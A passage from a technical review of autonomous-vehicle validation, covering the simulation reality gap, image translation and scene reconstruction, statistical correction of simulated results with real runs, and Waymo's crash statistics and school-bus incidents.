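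The similarity scores need the same caution. The mixed-reality images scored 0.93 for structural similarity in the obstacle tests, but only a box in the middle of each image was virtual. The rest was an ordinary photograph of the room, so the score for the whole image could hardly have been low.

The team also measured how well the virtual obstacles lined up with real ones. For a single obstacle 120 cm away, the two outlines had an intersection over union of 0.90. For two obstacles side by side at 160 cm, it was 0.29, probably because of lens distortion towards the edges of the image. Misplaced obstacles matter more in larger tests, where a car has to react to things far away or off to one side. A box is also much easier to insert convincingly than a pedestrian, whose clothing, shadow and movement could affect a learned detector.

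### How far 126 runs can carry the conclusion

Each cell in the results table is based on three to eight runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so mixed reality and the physical track could differ greatly even though their results match in N2. No failures in three runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 71%.

Some of the contrasts are stronger than these ranges suggest. If the end-to-end system had the same failure rate in simulated and physical N2 runs, a split of five out of five against none out of five would occur less than 1% of the time. Under the same assumption, a difference as large as the modular system's four failures against none in eight runs would occur about 8% of the time, and one as large as the end-to-end system's three against none in the new room would occur about 10% of the time. The false alarm is therefore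 well established for this car and scenario, but the evidence for the two cases of false confidence is weaker.

The team's rule for when to stop the physical runs also affects the 50% failure rate. In N1 and N2, they did at least five runs and continued until four had succeeded. The modular system's eighth run must therefore have been its fourth success, which means that four of the first seven failed. Those seven runs give a fairer estimate of the failure rate, 57%, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty from so few runs.

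The experiment had two rooms and three layouts. More runs on the same track would narrow these ranges but would not show what happens with other tracks or obstacles. In all four settings, the driving software ran on a workstation and sent commands to the car wirelessly, so even the physical tests left out the delays of an onboard computer.

The modular system's perception software was not learned either; it grouped depth points by a fixed rule. Its failures show how simulation can hide a perception fault, but not how often this happens with a neural network. The evidence of false confidence in a learned component comes from the three runs in the new room and from *Mind the Gap*.

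Both studies used Donkey Cars, and Stocco co-authored both, as well as *Simulator Ensembles*. Other groups would need to repeat the work on other vehicles to show which findings depend on this platform. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco acknowledge that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars, but to a different degree.

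### What 235 studies measured

Many studies have examined the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues searched a database of scientific literature in May 2026, found 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measured or reduced the gap in tests of driving systems. They limited the search to peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards, so unpublished company tests are missing.

Of the 235 studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Nearly all of them (94%) reported some measurement or validation, but often only of the part that the researchers had improved. For example, a study might show that simulated camera images had become more similar to photographs without testing whether the change affects how a car drives.

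The mapping sorts the measurements into four families: how closely sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies, or 26%, reported measurements from more than one family. The number that connect realistic sensor data with test verdicts is probably smaller, since some of the 61 may have combined other families, such as vehicle movement and driving behaviour. Measuring two things in one study doesn't establish that one caused the other. If a new simulator has both better images and a better tyre model, and its verdicts match those of real-world tests more often, either improvement could be responsible.

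Similar-looking images can produce different steering, as in the fog comparison by Ghalan and colleagues, so the link between image similarity and driving behavior needs testing. A simulator with crude images may also give correct verdicts for a system that hardly uses the missing detail. In the new room, the lidar-based modular system passed every simulated and physical run, while the camera-based system's verdicts reversed. Whether a simulator is realistic enough therefore depends partly on the driving system being tested.

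## Making simulation more realistic and combining it with real data

Developers can respond to the reality gap by making simulated sensor data more realistic or by using a small number of real runs to correct the simulator's results.

A simulator can be realistic in three senses. Its images may look real, the driving network may respond to them as it would to real images, or its test results may match those of physical runs. None of these guarantees the others. An image with the lane line 30 cm out of place can look flawless and still cause the network to steer the car off centre. A network may also steer a little differently on simulated images but pass and fail the same tests as it does in physical runs.

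### Translating simulated images

An image translator redraws each simulated frame to look like a real photograph. The simulator still determines where the road goes and where the other cars are, so the tester keeps control of the scenario.

CycleGAN, a widely used image translator, learns from two unmatched collections of images. One network, the generator, converts simulated images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs. With only these two networks, the generator could turn a simulated street into a convincing image of a different street. A second generator therefore converts the image back, and training penalizes differences from the original. pix2pix learns from matched pairs, with a penalty for every pixel that differs from the real photograph. Neural style transfer adjusts a single simulated image step by step until its textures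 match those of a sample photograph.

Translation typically goes wrong by changing an image's content along with its style. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, list missing objects, invented objects and colours that bleed into each other. If the translator erases a cyclist, the simulator still holds the cyclist's position and records a collision if the car hits it, although the network never received an image of the cyclist.

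Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, compared CycleGAN and style transfer with their own translator, SAEVAE. It uses two autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. The first, *V*, trains on the target images, so it reproduces similar images well and others badly. The team then freezes it and trains the second, *S*, on simulated images *x* to minimize

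$$L = \lVert S(x) - x \rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert V(S(x)) - S(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the output close to the simulated image. The second pushes it towards images that *V* can reproduce, and α sets the balance between them.

For lane keeping, they tested four steering networks offline, then in closed loop on 100 random roads in BeamNG. The table gives the average offline steering error and, for each network, the average number of times per road that at least half the car left the lane.

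| Images | Offline error | Autumn | Chauffeur | DAVE-2 | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training images | 0.245 | – | – | – | – |
| BeamNG, untranslated | 0.522 | 2.10 | 2.47 | 1.74 | 1.91 |
| BeamNG with SAEVAE | 0.364 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| BeamNG with CycleGAN | 0.469 | 1.59 | 2.15 | 1.76 | 1.36 |
| BeamNG with style transfer | 0.522 | 2.26 | 2.60 | 2.11 | 1.50 |

SAEVAE reduced the offline error by 30%. Amini and Nejati describe this result as an accuracy improvement of up to 57%, but 57% is how much SAEVAE closed the gap between BeamNG images and the networks' own kind of image. The largest fall in the number of lane departures was 40%, for Chauffeur. Amini and Nejati state that translators reduce the frequency and severity of failures by up to 80%, but that figure matches the increase in Autumn's average margin to the lane edge, from 1.18 to 2.13.

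The bigger problem is that the "real-world" images in this part of the study came from the Udacity simulator. Amini and Nejati acknowledge this and argue that the images closely resemble real ones. But the experiment shows only that translation helps a network trained in one simulator drive in another. There were no physical runs, so it doesn't test whether verdicts match reality, and fewer failures are an improvement only if the real car would also fail less often.

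The object-detection test did use real photographs, from the KITTI dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.0143 on real images, 0.0065 on simulated ones, 0.0079 with SAEVAE and 0.0038 with CycleGAN. The detector barely worked even on real photographs, so these differences are poor evidence for or against any translator.

Translation also slows the simulation. One second of simulated driving took 1.9 seconds to compute without a translator, 2.1 with SAEVAE, 2.7 with CycleGAN and 19.4 with style transfer.

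#### Checking the network's response

A tester needs matched pairs of real and simulated images to check whether a network responds the same way to both. Lambertenghi and Stocco used 1,064 pairs of KITTI photographs and their virtual copies for vehicle detection, and images from a small physical car and its simulation for lane keeping. They translated the simulated images with pix2pix and CycleGAN, then compared 13 measures of image quality with the networks' errors, their confidence and the parts of the image they relied on.

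The existing image measures did not consistently match the networks' behaviour, and how useful each translator was depended on the task. A developer who picks the translator with the best image score could therefore pick the wrong one. The most reliable measure was one that the team had tuned separately for each task. The study was done offline, so it links the images' appearance to the networks' responses but not to whether a driving test passes or fails.

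*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) also compares networks' responses to matched frames, using real images from KITTI and simulated ones from Virtual KITTI 2. The virtual camera follows the real camera's path frame by frame, so differences in viewpoint can't explain a difference in output. The paper tests a steering network and two networks that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Their parameters stay fixed. A network retrained on simulated images would adapt to them and hide the difference.

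*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an image translator trained on 2,559 matched images from a miniature car and its digital twin. A network trained on real images strayed from its route in the twin by an average of 28.0 cm without translation and 13.1 cm with it. This improvement makes the twin a better predictor of the real car only if the physical car's error is also closer to 13 cm than to 28 cm. The researchers also chose this translator from three candidates because it gave the lowest error in the twin, which favours a translator that makes driving easy over one that makes it realistic.

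Newer image generators produce more convincing pictures but can also change the content more. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which concerns images of car cabins, reports that such generators may move the driver's arms or shift the camera viewpoint. Either change can make the test oracle wrong, because the expected answer still describes the original scene. In road images, a lane line that moves during image translation would cause the same problem.

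### Reconstructing recorded streets

Reconstruction starts from a recording of a real street and builds a three-dimensional model that software can view from new positions. In Gaussian splatting, the model consists of a very large number of soft-edged coloured ellipsoids. To render a pixel, the software sorts the ellipsoids that cover it from near to far and blends their colours:

$$C = \sum_{k} c_k\,\alpha_k \prod_{j<k}(1-\alpha_j)$$

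Here c_k is the colour of ellipsoid *k* and α_k is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that the nearer ellipsoids let through. Training adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of every ellipsoid until the rendered images match the recorded ones. An older approach, the neural radiance field, stores the scene in a network that outputs colour and density for any point in space. Training fits this network to the recorded images in the same way.

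The fit only has to reproduce what the camera recorded along one path. On a straight road, a front camera barely moves sideways, so its images contain little information about how far away the objects directly ahead are. Suppose a post stands 20 m ahead, but the fit places a slightly larger post at 25 m. It looks right from the recorded path. If the simulated car moves 3 m to the side, the post appears

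$$3 \times \left(1 - \frac{20}{25}\right) = 0.6 \text{ m}$$

out of place. With a shift of 0.5 m, the error is only 10 cm. A sideways move can also reveal surfaces that the camera never recorded, such as the pavement behind a parked van, and the renderer then has nothing correct to show.

Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, measured this loss with real photographs. They fitted nine reconstruction methods to drives in some lanes and compared the rendered views with images from a drive in a different lane. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, fell from 20.7 decibels for views near the training path to 15.6 for the other lane. Because decibels are logarithmic, this drop means the mean squared pixel error more than tripled. Some of the increase may come from changes in light and parked cars between drives.

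One of the nine methods, VEGS, uses a learned image generator to guide the rendering of views that the recording lacks. It did slightly worse than plain splatting on views from the other lane (15.9 against 16.4 decibels) but much better when the camera only turned (23.3 against 19.5). Han and colleagues conclude that such generators do not fundamentally solve the problem of large changes in view.

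More recent methods have reduced the loss of image quality away from the recorded path but not removed it. *ExtraGS* (2025) models the road surface separately and claims better views away from the path. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) keeps lane markings clear after a 3 m shift, though one version becomes less reliable in the distant background. In *WildCity* (2026), every method compared produced worse images as the camera moved 1, 3 and then 5 m from the path. These studies all assess how the images look and do not test how a driving network responds to them.

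Image quality drops as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, so the most important safety results depend on the least reliable images. When a car starts to leave its lane, the worse images could push it further off course and cause a false alarm. The same problem affects a car that swerves around an obstacle, even when swerving is the correct response.

#### A street in Munich

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) examined images, driving behaviour and verdicts in one experiment. They recorded a 450 m residential street with a Volkswagen Passat, rebuilt the road and parked cars in CARLA, and added a splatting model for the camera images. A version of DAVE-2 then steered at 20 km/h on the real street, in plain CARLA and in the reconstruction.

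| | Real street | Reconstruction | Plain CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Image distance from the recording (FID) | – | 37.7 | 245.9 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and lower values mean greater similarity. The reconstruction was much closer to the recording by this measure, and the failures in plain CARLA look like false alarms.

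The reconstruction matched the real runs less closely in driving behaviour than in verdicts. In the reconstruction, the car was outside the corridor set by the real runs in 67% of samples, by an average of about half a metre in those samples. This deviation was not enough to cause a failure on this street, but it could decide the result of a test with less room.

The real car never failed, so the experiment could reveal false alarms in the reconstruction but not failures that the reconstruction missed. A reconstruction in which no car ever failed would have matched the real runs just as well. The experiment also had only three runs per setting, on one street, and the reconstruction had no moving traffic. A more demanding test would include a bend or an obstacle that the real car handles badly.

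### AlpaSim

AlpaSim is an open-source simulator from NVIDIA that runs driving systems in closed loop on reconstructed streets. A central program, the runtime, gets camera images for the car's current position from a renderer and sends them to the driving system, which returns a planned path. A controller and a physics model then move the car, a traffic model moves the other road users, and the cycle repeats. These parts run as separate services, so a laboratory can replace one without changing the rest. The driving system can also process one scene while another waits for images, which keeps the graphics processors busy.

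NVIDIA supplied about 900 reconstructed scenes at launch, each 20 seconds long, for a total of about five hours of driving. Testers can also add artificial delays, which is important because late commands can greatly affect steering.

NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge shows how outside teams use the simulator. In the version that Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, describe, the driving system makes a decision ten times a second while other road users replay their recorded motion. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from its route corridor. Otherwise the score is

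$$\min\left(\frac{p}{0.8},\,1\right)$$

where *p* is the car's progress relative to the recorded drive. The 4 m limit lets a run continue a full lane away from the recorded path, well into the range where Han and colleagues found poor images.

Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot, a driver-assistance system in use on real roads, and placed third. They also ran other systems on 433 scenes.

| System | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score | Scenes scoring zero |
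|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| openpilot, original | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |
| py123d_garage, trained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji, trained in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |

DrivoR had the best offline score in the table but scored zero in half the AlpaSim scenes. The two systems trained in AlpaSim did far better there despite lower offline scores. They may have learned to recover from their own mistakes, a skill offline tests hardly measure, or they may have learned the quirks of AlpaSim's images and vehicle model.

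Some evidence supports the first explanation. The layers of Lao Siji that process images stayed frozen, and most of the benefit of closed-loop training came from examples in which the car had to correct its own position. Lao Siji also did well in two other simulators without further training. But both simulators also reconstruct recorded streets and may share AlpaSim's faults, and in one of them, 68 of the 100 routes share source recordings with Lao Siji's training data.

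Some failures came from the simulation rather than the driving network. AlpaSim's controller follows a series of target positions with no penalty on steering. When a plan required harder braking than the car could manage, the controller steered instead, and the car spun. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes until the team added software that adjusted the plan. A real car with a different controller might have stopped too late instead of spinning.

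openpilot's own low score is also hard to interpret. It cannot turn at junctions, so it was bound to fail many scenes, but its plans also tended to fade to a stop in closed loop. Running the same version on some of the same real roads would show whether it stalls there too. All the benchmarks in this comparison are simulations or recordings, so the results rank driving systems without showing whether AlpaSim's verdicts match real ones.

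### Generating scenes with world models

A world model is a network trained on video to predict what the camera will record next, given the previous frames and the car's actions. If the simulated car turns left, the network generates a plausible view to the left, even of places that nobody recorded. World models can therefore produce images far from any recorded path, where reconstruction breaks down. But because they store no fixed model of the street, the street they generate may not match a real one. A parked car could change colour or position after a lorry has hidden it for a few seconds, and small errors can build up because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones.

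*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that replaces the reconstruction renderer in AlpaSim. Its designers had to change the simulator's main loop because video models generate frames in chunks. If a chunk covered 0.4 seconds, a steering command given during it could not affect the images until the next chunk. At 72 km/h, the car would travel up to 8 m before the images responded.

Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and other road users, or use text prompts to add snow or change the time of day. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where splatting fails, but acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in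 longer simulations.

The announcement supports these claims with videos and interactive lidar scenes, which show only that the output looks plausible. It includes no comparison of how Waymo's driving software responds to real and generated data, or of the resulting test verdicts. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) repeats the company's account and is not an independent check. Outsiders would need access to the model and matching real recordings to run such a check, and the announcement provides neither. The British company Wayve also develops driving world models, called GAIA, whose output needs the same checks.

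World models are attractive because they can simulate rare events, but those simulations are also the hardest to verify. Waymo probably has few recordings of elephants to compare with its simulated lidar data. It could still test the method on ordinary drives by giving the model only the camera images and comparing the lidar data it generates with what the car's lidar recorded. It could also run the driving software on both sets of lidar data and compare the resulting plans. Good results would make the simulated elephant more credible, but they would not prove that the model gets unfamiliar shapes right.

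### Correcting simulation with real runs

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, provided that its results rise and fall with the real ones. Suppose testers want to know how close a car comes, on average, to the nearest other vehicle at junctions. They drive 100 junctions for real and find an average of 10 m. In simulations of the same 100 junctions, the average is 9 m. They then simulate 1,000 more junctions and get 8.5 m. The larger sample suggests that the 100 junctions were slightly easier than usual, so the testers should lower their real estimate by some fraction of the half-metre difference. With a fraction of 0.8, the new estimate is

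$$10 + 0.8 \times (8.5 - 9) = 9.6 \text{ m}$$

The simulator's results are about a metre too low, but this error is in both simulated averages and cancels out.

Statisticians call this method control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to driving. With *n* paired runs and *k* further simulated ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

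where F_i is the result of a real run, G_i the result of its simulated partner, G'_j the result of an extra simulated run and β the fraction. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)$$

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. As *k* grows, the factor in brackets approaches 1 − r². More simulation can't reduce it further, so the correlation sets a limit on how many real runs the method can save.

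| Correlation *r* | 1 − r² | Real runs needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 19 |

A correlation of 0.7 between simulated and real results halves the number of real runs needed, but a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%, even with unlimited simulation. Stocco and colleagues matched simulated and physical laps of a model car. A rough calculation from their published counts gives a correlation of about 0.63 between the simulated and physical pass/fail verdicts, which would have saved at most 40% of the physical laps.

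#### The Sim2Val results

Luo and colleagues combined real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, using the same driving software in both. At junctions, they had 138 pairs of real and simulated runs, plus 781 extra simulated runs. Adding simulation cut the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real runs. The estimate moved from 10.6 ± 2.0 m to 9.6 ± 0.8 m (95% confidence). On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance of the same measure fell by 69.5%.

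The paper does not name the simulator used in this study, but NVIDIA states that it was AlpaSim and presents the result as evidence that AlpaSim is realistic. The correlation was above 0.9, so the simulated results tracked the real ones. But part of that agreement comes from the recordings. If the nearest car was 30 m away in the real scene, it starts about 30 m away in the reconstruction too, regardless of image quality. The method needs a high correlation across easy and hard scenes, but that correlation does not show that the driving network responded correctly to the images. To test that, the team could compare how the car's own path differed between real and simulated runs of the same scene.

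When simulated and real results correlate weakly, Luo and colleagues train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated result and a description of the scene. They tested this on a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Without this network, using the simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training the network on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62.

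They calculate that 145 real runs could then replace 200. However, the 50 pairs used for training can't be used again in the estimate, so the total is 195 real runs, only five fewer. Training on pairs from other kinds of scene avoids the 50 extra runs. This worked in their tests on nuPlan, where closed-loop results took the place of real runs and open-loop results, which need less compute, took the place of simulated ones.

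*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) later applied a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to robots that handle objects. This method also combines a small set of paired trials with many simulated ones to correct the simulator's bias and obtain valid confidence intervals. The saving for road vehicles still has to be measured separately.

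#### Pairs without rare events

The method works well for averages of quantities that vary in every run, but it can fail for crashes. Suppose a tester has 200 paired runs, none of which ended in a real crash. The real results are then all zero, so their covariance with the simulated results is zero, and so is β. The simulated crashes therefore have no effect on the estimate, which is a crash rate of zero with a variance of zero, even though 200 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 1.5%.

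The tester could set β to 1 by hand. If the simulated runs paired with the real ones also had no crashes, and 10,000 extra simulated runs had five, the estimate would be 5 in 10,000. But this is just the simulator's crash rate, and with no crashes in any pair, the tester can't check whether the simulated crashes are realistic. If low sun causes most real crashes and the simulator doesn't model it, neither choice of β will correct the estimate.

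Even when the pairs include crashes, the reduction in real runs can be small. Suppose 1% of real runs end in a crash, and the simulator predicts the same number of crashes, but only half of them match real ones. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is then only 0.49, even though they agree in 99% of runs, and the method reduces the number of real runs needed by at most 24%.

Luo and colleagues limit their claims to averages and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work. A car could keep an average distance of 9.6 m and still come within centimetres of somebody once in a thousand junctions. They also assume that the paired and extra runs are random samples from the conditions of interest, but test teams often seek out difficult situations. If the extra simulated junctions are busier than the ones a car will meet in service, the correction moves the estimate in the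 wrong direction.

Testers could deliberately collect some pairs of simulated and real runs in dangerous situations, for example with soft targets on a closed track, and weight them as in importance sampling. The estimated crash rate would still depend on how often these situations are assumed to occur in traffic, but the pairs would provide evidence on whether simulated crashes correspond to real ones.

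## Evidence from public roads: mileage, crash rates and failures after deployment

Driving on public roads has no reality gap, because nothing is simulated. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before their absence is much evidence of safety.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of λ deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is then e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs a distance that a fleet with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death. With the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is

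$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this figure from US traffic deaths and mileage for 2013, in a report for RAND, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million.

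Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes even longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance moves a count of 44 up or down by about 6.6 (its square root), so a difference of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also gives 5 billion miles as RAND's figure for a 20% improvement, but criticizes such models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy matters little for a count of 44, and it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact probability of no deaths.

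However, 275 million miles is not a suitable pass mark for a fleet of driverless taxis. The national rate includes motorways and country roads. It also counts each death once, whereas a fleet's record includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it. Waymo points out that the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's record with a rate per crash makes the fleet look worse than it is.

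### New software and old miles

The calculation assumes that the fleet's death rate stays the same for all 275 million miles, but developers change the software several times a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reports in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo put one release into broad use in mid-September 2025 and replaced it between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA (2025) estimates that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, so they drove roughly 16 million miles on that release.

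If nobody died in those 16 million miles, the release could still have had a death rate of up to 19 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence, which is 17 times the human rate. EVwire (2026) reported that Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week by 2026. At that pace, one release would need 16 months to reach 275 million miles. Miles driven with earlier software still count as evidence if the new software drives in the same way, but a tester would need to show that it does.

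Changes in the rate of more frequent events can be detected in fewer miles. At their usual rate, Waymo's cars would have about 11 crashes with an injury in 16 million miles, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out. The crash count would not reveal a release that introduced a new but rare danger, or one that made the cars break traffic law without hitting anything.

Waymo combines all its software releases when it reports crash rates. It argues that splitting the data would reduce statistical power, that studies of earlier safety features also combined different versions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining releases is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far. To judge the next release, Waymo relies on a separate assessment before deployment.

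### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are derived from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
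|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo calculates the benchmark by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drive in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The human injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

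People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

The size of the reduction differs between types of crash. The next table covers most of the injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
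|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes no fault information, so the total does not distinguish crashes in which a Waymo was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle. Even if other drivers caused most of these crashes, it would be useful to know whether Waymo's cars brake when the drivers behind them don't expect it.

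Waymo's method has been peer reviewed, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. Over those miles, the reductions were 96% for intersection crashes and 92% for pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). The reductions have barely changed now that the mileage is nearly five times as high.

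Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and too few freeway miles to include them at all. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag are also too rare to judge, with nine against an expected 13. The record can't be used to assess driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much of it. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

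For deaths, the outcome that matters most, Waymo cites simulation rather than road data. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The evidence on deaths therefore still depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

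### Objections and an independent check

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

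Another objection is that driverless cars may have fewer injury crashes partly because they have no driver who could get hurt, and sometimes no passengers. Waymo has a good answer, which is that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81% fewer injury crashes,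 which is close to Waymo's own figure.

The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so if the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo drove few miles. The analysis is independent, but it relies on crash reports written by the companies and mileage supplied by Waymo.

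IIHS mainly criticizes the federal data. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but therefore could not calculate either company's crash rate. It considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Crash rates are also limited as evidence about a learned component because they describe the whole service, including lidar, maps, remote assistants and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. A prediction network could get worse without affecting the crash rate if the rest of the system compensated.

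### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal in every US state. Waymo told NHTSA that the problem began with a software release on 20 August, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that makes them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, Waymo said, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

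Waymo does not say whether the prediction method is learned. If it is, which seems likely, the case illustrates a weakness of displacement error discussed earlier, which is that forecasts can improve on average while a decision that relies on them gets worse. The feature for priority vehicles existed before the August release without causing this behaviour, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem.

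The recall report doesn't describe the tests that the August release had passed. Waymo may well have tested school-bus scenarios. But these cars typically slowed or stopped and then set off too early, so they would have passed a simulated test that ended once the car had stopped.

Field monitoring detected the first case on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and all affected cars had the corrected software by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, but no collisions.

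The August release can't account for every incident, because Atlanta's schools had counted cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, two weeks after the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

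The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would not reveal this failure.

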